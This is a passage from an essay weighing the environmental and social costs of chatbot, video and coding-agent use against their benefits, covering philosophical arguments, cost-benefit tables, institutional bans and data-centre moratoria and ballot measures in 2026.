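This dispute matters for chatbots because their combined emissions shorten lives. If a billion people each asked 30 short questions a day, a year of the resulting emissions would, by Broome's estimate, take away about 930 years of healthy life, equivalent to 31 people each losing 30 years.

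Scanlon allows activities that put lives at risk if people take reasonable precautions, since nobody could live a normal life without imposing some risk on others. If we could compare only one victim's lost decades with one user's convenience, we would have to forbid generative AI, along with most driving and a lot of heating. Scanlon's position seems the best, and it directs the complaint mainly at companies. A labeller who outlines corpses all day without counselling is in a situation a bit like Jones's, and doubling the lowest pay at Sama would cost each chatbot user less than a cent. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the turbines in Memphis lacked pollution controls, which would also be a failure to take reasonable precautions.

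### Luxury emissions

In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue objects to treating all greenhouse gas emissions alike. A poor farmer's rice field releases methane, and so does much of what rich people do for comfort, directly or through the fuel it burns. If growing less rice were the cheapest way to reduce emissions, a simple cost-benefit analysis might favor it. Shue thinks it is unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep their luxuries.

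By his distinction, a video of a dancing dog and most everyday chat are luxuries. A blind person's use of a chatbot to read the dose on a medicine bottle is much closer to a necessity. The distinction gives a good reason for the exceptions some critics make for disabled people, which otherwise look arbitrary.

But the distinction doesn't show that luxuries are wrong. Most emissions in rich countries come from things people could live without, and someone who wants to cut them should start with whatever gives the least enjoyment per kilogram emitted. Thirty short answers a day emit about 1.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year. In The Climate Brink, Hausfather estimates that his own coding agents emit about 370 kilograms a year, roughly half as much as one return flight between San Francisco and New York. That flight therefore emits as much as about 500 years of short answers, so Shue's argument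 gives people a reason to reconsider holiday flights long before they reconsider asking a chatbot for a packing list.

### Rights that benefits can't cancel

If a thief gives the stolen money to ten people who enjoy it more than the owner did, the theft is still wrong. Many philosophers think people have rights that others may not violate just because the total benefit is larger. On this view, Anthropic couldn't justify downloading seven million pirated books by showing that readers gained more from Claude than authors lost. Much of Bartz's and Schuurkes's case is about rights of this sort, so estimates of electricity use don't address it.

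Compensation can repair some of the damage, as the $1.5 billion settlement did for some of the authors. However, whoever copies the books has a duty to ask the authors first. A person who later asks the model for a recipe violates the authors' right to be asked only if using the model makes that person complicit in the copying.

The law professor Gregory Keating defends a less absolute version of this view in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. He argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because a serious physical injury stops people from pursuing almost any life they might choose. He points out that American safety rules commonly require more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would. By his reasoning, a regulator could make a company install filters on its turbines even if the filters cost $30 million and prevented only $20 million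 of illness.

The right not to be put at risk by other people needs some lower limit, though. If it were absolute, nobody could light a fire or drive to work. The harm from the electricity used for one prompt must fall far below any workable limit, whereas the harm from months of viewing child abuse without proper care is far above it.

### When harm always outweighs pleasure

Bowman's rule that harm always outweighs pleasure is much stricter than Keating's. He doesn't think good and bad are quantities, and calls it a "stupid question" whether to kill one man to save two. His main complaint about utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, is that it "exists to justify harm". He has a point, since people have excused terrible things by appealing to a greater total.

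Bowman's rule would also forbid barbecues, fireworks, heated swimming pools and most holidays, because each adds some pollution for the sake of pleasure. He tries to limit this by holding people responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee. He thinks the source of the electricity is too uncertain to justify forbidding the use of a model. But more than half of American electricity comes from nonrenewable sources, so an American can easily foresee that using more of it will cause some emissions.

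He also says that his rule gives no answer when every option does harm, which is a bigger problem than he seems to realise. Someone who spends 30 minutes writing a letter on a 50-watt laptop uses 25 watt-hours. With a chatbot, the letter might take five minutes and about 4.5 watt-hours, including the electricity the chatbot uses. Both options cause some pollution, so the rule can't be used to choose between them, even though one uses more than five times as much electricity. If the rule ignores harms that small, it gives no reason to avoid the prompt either.

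### Three uses in dollars and minutes

Cost-benefit analysis is the only approach that produces a figure, so this section uses it and lists separately what it leaves out. The table below covers the same three users, with the climate and air pollution costs from earlier sections. The benefits are harder to estimate than the costs.

For the chat user, the table uses $137 a year, the median value that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for all generative AI. Someone who asks 30 questions every day probably values it more. Nobody has a good estimate for videos, so the table assumes that making one is worth five cents more to the user than whatever they would otherwise do for fun.

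The agent user saves three hours a week over 46 working weeks. Three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week, which is between the 4% and 18% savings in METR's follow-up trial. At $50 an hour, the time saved over the year is worth $6,900, and a subscription at an assumed $200 a month reduces the benefit to $4,500.

| A year of use | 30 short answers a day | One video a day for fun | 20 agent tasks per working day |
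|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user, after any fee | $137 | $18 | $4,500 |
| Climate damage | $0.28 | $3.40 | $52 |
| Air pollution | $0.17 | $2.10 | $32 |
| Benefit minus these costs | $136 | $13 | $4,400 |
| Time saved that covers the climate damage | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Time saved that covers both costs | Under 2 minutes | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Not priced, for this use | Practice that a learner misses | Viewers' wasted time, illustrators' lost work | Mistakes others must fix, juniors not hired |
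| Not priced, for all three | Pirated books, labellers' conditions, political harm, catastrophic risk | The same | The same |

Each break-even time is the cost divided by Caltrans's $16.45 an hour. Using the federal figure for local personal trips, $21.80 an hour, would shorten them all by about a quarter.

To cover the climate damage, the chat user needs to save one minute a year, over nearly 11,000 answers, and the agent user needs to save about two and a half seconds per task. A programmer whose time is worth $50 an hour would have to save 1.7 hours a year to cover the agent's climate damage and air pollution combined, and 48 hours to cover the subscription. Anyone who finds a coding agent worth its price is therefore almost certainly saving enough time to cover its pollution too.

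A video made for fun doesn't save time, so the minutes in that column only give a sense of scale. The enjoyment each video provides has to be worth about 1.5 cents more than what the alternative would provide.

### Which inputs reverse the result

Economists disagree widely about the social cost of carbon. At the low end, researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography estimated $97 a tonne, nearly double an earlier estimate, after adding damage to the ocean, as Jacobo (2026) reported in *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*. UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon* gives just over $280. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate more than $1,200.

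| Social cost of carbon per tonne | Short answers: break-even | Videos: break-even | Agents: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $97 | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| $190 | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| $280 | 1.5 minutes | 18 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| $1,200 | 6.5 minutes | 79 minutes | 20 hours |

The highest estimate, Bilal and Känzig's $1,200, differs because it uses a different measure of temperature. Most earlier studies looked at what happens to a country's economy in an unusually hot year. Bilal and Känzig used the average temperature of the whole planet. Ruhland (2026) explains in *Have Economists Been Underestimating the Cost of Climate Change?* that this average is more closely tied to droughts, heatwaves and other extremes. They could be right, but the world has only one average temperature each year, so they had few data points. It makes sense to treat $1,200 as a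 high estimate that can't be ruled out.

Even at $1,200, the chat user needs to save less than seven minutes a year to justify the cost. Heavier text use doesn't change the conclusion. Bahi describes an office worker who asks for 30 short answers and 10 reasoning answers a day and also chats about five long documents. That takes seven times as much energy and costs about $3.20 a year in climate damage and air pollution. Ostrovsky estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the experiments and abandoned models that came before it. At that rate, 30 messages a day cost 81 cents a year. The benefit would have to be almost nothing for any of these costs to outweigh it, and even the median of 52 cents a month in the December 2024 survey comes to over $6 a year.

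The result for videos changes with the assumptions. At $1,200 a tonne, each video causes about six cents of climate damage, more than the five cents of enjoyment in the table. At the top of Bahi's energy range, it causes about 12 cents of climate damage and air pollution even at $190 a tonne. At the bottom of the range, it causes a twentieth of a cent. Whether a daily video for fun is worth its pollution therefore depends on how much energy a commercial service uses and how much more fun the video is than a free alternative, and nobody has measured either well.

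Whether agents are worth their costs depends most on whether they save time. In METR's first trial, they made experienced programmers slower, and users who are slowed down lose time and money even without counting the pollution. Using agents for entertainment isn't necessarily wasteful, though. Hausfather, for example, used them to make games about axolotls (a kind of salamander) with his daughter. At 150 watt-hours, each prompt cost the rest of the world about two cents.

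Counting catastrophic risk can reverse the conclusion about any paid use. With each life valued at $1 million, the earlier formula gives a $240 subscription an expected harm of $160 if a year of the industry's work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction and 1% of the subscription speeds up that work. This is more than the median user's $137 benefit. If the added chance is only 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm falls to $16 and the benefit exceeds it. People who disagree about this risk can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every electricity figure.

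### The balance for the industry

American users' surplus from generative AI was about $172 billion a year in March 2026. AI-focused data centres worldwide cause about $10 billion a year in climate damage, plus another $7 billion in damage from air pollution if the American rate holds everywhere. On these figures, the benefits to Americans alone are about ten times the worldwide environmental damage.

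Other estimates could erase that margin. At the median user's valuation, the surplus would be only about $16 billion, slightly less than the damage, although this excludes the benefits to people in other countries. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) attributes 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to AI. If the world emits about 55 billion tonnes a year, that is 660 million tonnes, or $125 billion of damage at $190 a tonne. This emissions figure is more than three times what the IEA's projections imply for all data centres, so it must include a lot besides the electricity data centres use. At $1,200 a tonne, the damage would be nearly $800 billion and would exceed the surplus.

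When we assess the whole industry, we have to count harms that are negligible in the case of a single user. They include illness near the turbines in Southaven, lost work for translators and young programmers, political donations, and the use of models for surveillance. Nobody has a credible price for all of these, but we can calculate how large they would have to be to outweigh the benefits. After subtracting environmental damage, about $155 billion of the surplus remains, or roughly $450 for each American. A person who would give up $450 a year to live in a country without the political and social harms of AI should conclude that the industry's benefits don't justify its costs. Some people would surely pay that much, and others would find the idea absurd.

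Catastrophic risk affects the industry's balance of costs and benefits far more than its emissions do, if expert estimates of that risk deserve even a little weight. At $1 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion, so an added one-in-52,000 chance of that would cancel the whole $155 billion. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates are thousands of times higher, but they cover the total risk, not the amount added by one more year of work. The possible benefits of stronger AI also count in full. If a year of the industry's work eventually prevented 600,000 deaths, or 1% of the roughly 60 million that occur each year, that would be worth another $600 billion and raise the break-even risk to about one in 11,000.

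Even if generative AI's benefits exceed its costs, that wouldn't justify everything the industry does. Suppose pollution controls for a group of turbines cost $5 million and prevent $20 million in health damage. Running the turbines without them is then unjustified, however much people enjoy the chatbot, because the industry could provide the same benefit with less harm. Since abolishing the industry is rarely an option, it is more useful for legislators to compare today's industry with a better-regulated one.

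The philosopher Daniel Davis (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Sustainable?*, thinks that comparing energy used with energy saved is too narrow even for assessing the whole industry. He follows Aimee van Wynsberghe and Henrik Skaug Sætra in calling for a "structural" analysis, which includes who owns the models and how the owners use their power. For instance, a model can generate misinformation about the climate. Davis describes a paper written by Grok 3 that cast doubt on human-caused warming. A journal published it 12 days after submission, and a blog post promoting it got more than a million views. An assessment of the industry should include such effects, but they are additional costs to weigh and don't show that weighing is a mistake. Davis doesn't estimate their size.

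### Common mistakes in the arithmetic

Davis also makes the most common mistake, which is to judge a single answer by the total electricity and water that data centres use. He describes an advertisement in which someone asks Gemini how to tell whether food is spicy without tasting it and is told to smell it. After listing data centres' share of the world's electricity and the 31 billion litres of water that Google's data centres evaporated in 2024, he asks whether we need "power-hungry" algorithms for that. But Google's data centres also run its search engine and YouTube. The question is silly, but a short answer causes only about four thousandths of a cent of climate damage and air pollution, which at Caltrans's rate is worth a hundredth of a second of someone's time.

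Defenders of AI often count only carbon. A calculation that a year of chat does 28 cents of climate damage doesn't show that AI is harmless, because it leaves out air pollution, which adds more than half as much again, and every harm without a dollar value. Masley is more careful than many people who repeat his figures. He defends one person's use of chatbots but accepts that AI more broadly is bad for local environments.

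Another mistake is to give chatbots credit for medical discoveries made with other programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it is not a chatbot. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) found the same confusion in prominent claims about AI's benefits for the climate, most of which concerned what it calls "traditional" AI rather than consumer chatbots.

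The distinction is less clear than it used to be because general-purpose models now produce discoveries too, including the mathematical results that impressed Christiano. These discoveries count as benefits of the industry as a whole. A person who asks for a packing list can claim a little of the credit only if their fee or data supported the research. By the same reasoning, they would share the blame for the lobbying and dangerous models that their contribution also supported.

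It is also easy to count a harm twice. European power stations have recently paid about $93 for a permit to emit each tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ruhland, so electricity prices there already include about half of the $190, and only the rest is still an externality. If the harm attributed to each prompt includes a share of the harm from training, adding training separately counts it twice. When an illustrator loses a $200 commission to an image generator, the client keeps the $200, so calling the whole amount a loss to society ignores the client's gain. Adding air pollution to climate damage is not double counting, however, because damage to people's lungs is separate from the effects of a warmer planet.

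Benefits can also be counted twice. The $172 billion estimate probably includes some of the time that AI saves people at work, so anyone who adds a separate figure for productivity has to subtract the value of that time first.

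## Acting on the answer: abstaining, limiting use and setting rules

Someone who accepts only part of the ethical-use argument has options between giving up generative AI and ignoring its costs. The table lists the main ones, from strictest to loosest.

| Option | What a person has to believe to choose it |
|---|---|
| Give up generative AI entirely | Every user shares responsibility for the harm, and even large benefits, such as a blind person's independence, can't justify it |
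| Use it only where it adds real value | Users share responsibility, and convenience can't justify the harm but larger benefits can |
| Use smaller or local models | Users answer for the electricity or revenue they add, and shouldn't cause more harm than a task requires |
| Change provider | One company behaves worse than its rivals, and its customers support it |
| Offset the harm | Users answer for the harm they cause, but can make up for it by preventing as much elsewhere |
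| Keep using it and press for better rules | The industry does serious harm, but governments and companies can prevent it better than users can |

### Two bans and the reasons for them

John R. Platt, who edits the environmental news site The Revelator, has banned its writers from using generative AI, mainly because of the energy and water it uses and the pollution it causes. He also mentions invented facts, books used without consent and bad prose. He urges readers to give it up too, for emails, school papers and "even for fun". He makes exceptions for science that involves enormous amounts of data and for research into making AI use less power, so he accepts that a large enough benefit can justify the costs.

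The Science, Technology, and Public Policy programme at the University of Michigan doesn't use generative AI for the text or images in its publications. The programme's *Why We Do Not Use Generative AI* gives five reasons: environmental and social costs, accuracy, the trust of the community groups it works with, copyright, and its students' learning. The paper compares using AI as a student to using a forklift at the gym.

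For text, the environmental reason is the weakest of these. If 50 writers would each have asked a chatbot 30 short questions a day, a ban prevents about $14 of climate damage a year at the rates used earlier, and cleaner power would reduce that figure. But legislators use STPP's research, so it would need to be accurate however data centres were powered. An institution can defend a ban much more easily by citing concern for the quality of its own work, as STPP mostly does.

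Bans also tempt people to hide their use of AI. De Fine Licht expects students to do this if their university bans it. Platt had received dozens of AI-written submissions in a few months by the time he announced his ban. He says he recognises them immediately, but he can't count the ones he missed. He also blacklists anyone who submits an AI-generated article, so he could punish honest writers by mistake. An editor who wrongly suspected one honest writer in 100 would blacklist ten of every 1,000 who had kept the rule.

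### Advice to use it less

The University of Utah's *Environmental Considerations of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises people to use AI only where it adds real value, not as a default assistant for everyday tasks and entertainment. It suggests that each person write a short code of conduct. One sample principle is to choose "low-energy methods" such as web searches or drafting by hand for basic tasks.

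The sample principle is partly mistaken, since drafting a letter on a laptop can use more electricity than having a chatbot write it. Web searches also often include AI answers now. Wilkes (2026) defends "informed refusal" in *Generative AI Can Write Without Damaging the Environment*, but reports that she used generative AI whenever she searched Google until she learned to turn off its summaries. People can't easily follow a rule against AI when companies build it into search engines, word processors and phones.

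The Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, draft guidance for British civil servants, recommends first considering a simpler tool, such as a spreadsheet. For those who do need AI, it recommends picking the smallest model that will do the job and using few, short prompts, with no need to say thank you.

The choice of model affects energy use far more than the thank-yous do. By Bahi's figures, replacing one reasoning answer with a short one saves as much energy as leaving out 13 thank-yous, even if each thank-you uses as much as a normal question. According to the guidance, users of Microsoft Copilot can't change the model, so they can't follow its most useful advice.

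Julie's Bicycle, a British charity that works on climate change with the arts, published *Shaping Ethical AI Use* in October 2026 for freelancers and small creative organisations. The guide includes a decision tree to help them match their use of AI to their values, with options ranging from reducing the footprint of everyday administration to giving up AI completely. It also includes an "AI rider", a set of terms that an artist can bring to negotiations with venues and funders. The rider could achieve more than the decision tree, because a venue that accepts it also changes its own conduct.

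### Whether people change what they do

There is little evidence on whether information or advice changes people's behaviour. Graves, Larrieu and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFootprint*, gave nine students a browser extension that showed the energy and water behind their ChatGPT use. After every seven queries, a message suggested taking a break. The students said they learned a lot, and several felt guilty. But over the week their total queries rose by 18.6%. Four students used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one didn't change.

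That increase doesn't show that the extension backfired, because one student with a lot of writing to do sent 16 times as many queries as before. But the extension used a figure of 2.9 watt-hours per query, more than eight times Bahi's estimate, so even an exaggerated footprint didn't reliably discourage use. Some of the students thought their own use was too small to matter. Angelina Silvestri, a student who contributed to Ahuja's article, uses AI every day and admits that she "has not meaningfully changed her behavior" despite knowing about the damage.

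Giving people an easy alternative may work better. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with three settings, from energy-efficient to high-performance, and 11 volunteers used it for five days. They chose the efficient setting for 56% of their prompts. The researchers estimate that this used 47% less energy than using the strongest model every time. That probably overstates the saving, since the volunteers might not otherwise have used the strongest model for every prompt. The volunteers also came from the researchers' own networks and received daily reminders.

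The whole group saved about 145 watt-hours, slightly less than a coding agent uses for one task in Bahi's estimates. Per person, that would be about one kilowatt-hour a year, or seven cents of climate damage. The strongest model accounted for 89% of the energy but less than a quarter of the prompts, so the heaviest uses offer the largest savings. If the agent user described earlier could run half of their tasks on a model that needs a tenth of the energy, that would save about 310 kilowatt-hours a year. *When LLMs Slow Down* (2026) explores a similar option, letting students accept slower answers in exchange for lower emissions.

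### Local models, other providers and offsets

Running a small model on a personal computer avoids paying an AI company, but it doesn't necessarily save electricity. A 50-watt laptop that takes 30 seconds to write an answer uses 0.42 watt-hours, slightly more than Bahi's figure for a commercial chatbot. A local model therefore suits someone who, like Bowman, objects more to how powerful the industry is than to its emissions.

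Choosing a provider for environmental reasons is harder than leaving one over its politics, as QuitGPT's supporters did. The University of Utah advises people to compare companies' footprints, but says in the same document that tracing their carbon and water impacts is "nearly impossible" because so little information is available.

Offsetting emissions is cheap if the offsets work, but Probst and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of carbon-credit projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. At that rate, the agent user would have to buy credits for about 1.7 tonnes to cancel 276 kilograms. At $10 a tonne, that costs $17 a year, little compared with the subscription. But carbon credits don't clean the air in Southaven or pay for a data labeller's counselling, and nobody knows how large a donation would need to be to offset catastrophic risk.

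### Rules aimed at the wrong people

A junior programmer whose employer requires her to use a coding agent can't follow a personal code of conduct without risking her job. Blaming her for her manager's choice would be unfair. Employers can choose an efficient model as the default, turn off AI features that nobody needs and demand energy figures from suppliers. One such decision can affect thousands of people who would never read the guidance.

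Wilkes worries that counting one's own footprint "might be exactly what the industry wants", a phrase from an article in The Atlantic. She mentions that the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which shifts responsibility from companies to their customers. Silvestri similarly complains that a customer who feels slightly guilty but carries on is still profitable.

They are right about the scale. If 1,000 office workers each gave up 30 short answers a day, they would save about 3,700 kilowatt-hours a year. A 100-megawatt data centre at full power uses that much in a little over two minutes. An office could probably do more good by sending one person to a hearing about where a data centre will go and how it will get its power than by spending a month debating how staff should use chatbots.

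### Pausing construction

New York was the first American state to pause large data centres. In June, its legislature passed a bill with a one-year halt and protections for households, according to French's *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (2026). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order, which pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts until officials finish studying their effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

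The order doesn't affect local permits, and it exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research (MeriTalk SLG, *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*). On 2 December, some lawmakers were urging Hochul to sign a stricter bill when it reaches her (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

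A pause affects far more electricity than a single user can. One 50-megawatt data centre running at full power uses as much in a year as 118 million people who each ask 30 short questions a day. But a company that can't build in New York may build in another state, just as another customer may use the chips that a student leaves free. The other state's grid could easily be dirtier, because upstate New York gets much of its electricity from dams and nuclear plants. If a 100-megawatt data centre moved to a grid that emits 0.2 kilograms more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 175,000 tonnes a year, or $33 million of climate damage. A state's pause therefore protects local air and water more reliably than it protects the climate.

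Macdonald (2026), in *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, argues that a moratorium is justified only if the harm noticeably worsens climate change or shortages, can't be fixed by narrower rules, or is lasting. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. On the first, he compares AI to a housemate who takes one doughnut from a box of 20, which is less upsetting than taking one from a box of three.

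That comparison may work for the world's water, but a town with a shrinking aquifer has the box of three. His claim that the harm is temporary relies on energy use per prompt falling, but total use keeps rising. The argument for narrower rules is much stronger, since lawmakers cut car pollution by requiring cleaner engines, without banning cars. It works well against a permanent ban but less well against a pause like New York's, which gives officials time to write such rules before companies build things that will last for decades.

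### The votes of November 2026

American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures about data centres in 2026 by 13 November, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Most of the votes took place on 3 November, but sources differ on the number. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41, while *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) uses 45.

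Ten towns and cities in Ohio voted for charter restrictions on very large data centres, several with 70% or more in favour, as Ruddock (2026) describes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Residents usually organise a vote where they already oppose a project, so these results don't show how other American towns would vote. But the large majorities suggest the opposition goes well beyond a few activists.

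The one exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments. The proposal would have required independent checks and a public hearing, but wouldn't have affected the data centre already under construction. The mayor says the vote was not simply a referendum on data centres, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). He had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, and the resident who led the campaign for reviews told Fortune that people learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began.

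The elections may lead to larger pauses in data center development. Texas's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections, and wants to stop developers using nondisclosure agreements (Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, counted 12 of 34 newly elected governors as supporters of a ban or moratorium. These proposals may not all succeed. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

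### Charges and disclosure

Governments can also let companies build data centres but make them pay towards the grid. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that New York plans to require developers to contribute to grid upgrades. Like Virginia's minimum payments, such charges keep households from paying for a data centre's power lines, but households can still face higher electricity prices in a shared market such as PJM's.

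A separate charge could cover pollution. At the rates used earlier, it would be about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than American factories typically pay for the electricity itself. If companies passed it on, the chat user would pay an extra 45 cents a year and the agent user $84. Neither would need to work out whether a particular request was worth the pollution, because the price would include it. Macdonald likes the idea of a pollution tax but worries that rich companies would pay it and carry on. Even then, the tax would raise public money that could be spent on clinics or cleaner power.

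Disclosure is cheaper and would make several other options work better. The European Union already requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, but it publishes the results mainly as national totals. Even figures for each building wouldn't show how much electricity went to chat and how much to video. A more useful rule would require companies to publish each product's total energy use and number of requests. People could then compare providers, and researchers wouldn't have to rely on estimates such as 2.9 watt-hours per query.

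### Does private restraint help to win public rules?

Public rules address AI's harms more directly than private restraint does. A regulator can require filters on a turbine, whereas a person who stops using a chatbot reduces pollution only if the company eventually runs the turbine less. Voters also didn't have to give up AI to support such rules. They passed nearly all of the 2026 measures while ChatGPT's audience grew past a billion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

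Defenders of restraint reply that it builds support for public rules. A person who gives something up shows that they take the problem seriously, and may persuade others to do the same. Some evidence for this comes from climate politics, where Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) found that people were less willing to support a climate policy if its advocate had a large carbon footprint. An environmental magazine that used AI pictures to illustrate an article against data centres might have the same problem.

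But restraint can reduce support for public rules. In experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, Werfel (2017) found that those asked to report their own energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher carbon tax, apparently because they felt enough was already happening. Neither study was about AI, and both effects could be real. Restraint seems most likely to help when other people can see it and it includes a demand. For example, OpenAI faces pressure when a university refuses to renew its ChatGPT contract without energy figures, but not when an employee quietly stops sending the chatbot thank-you messages.
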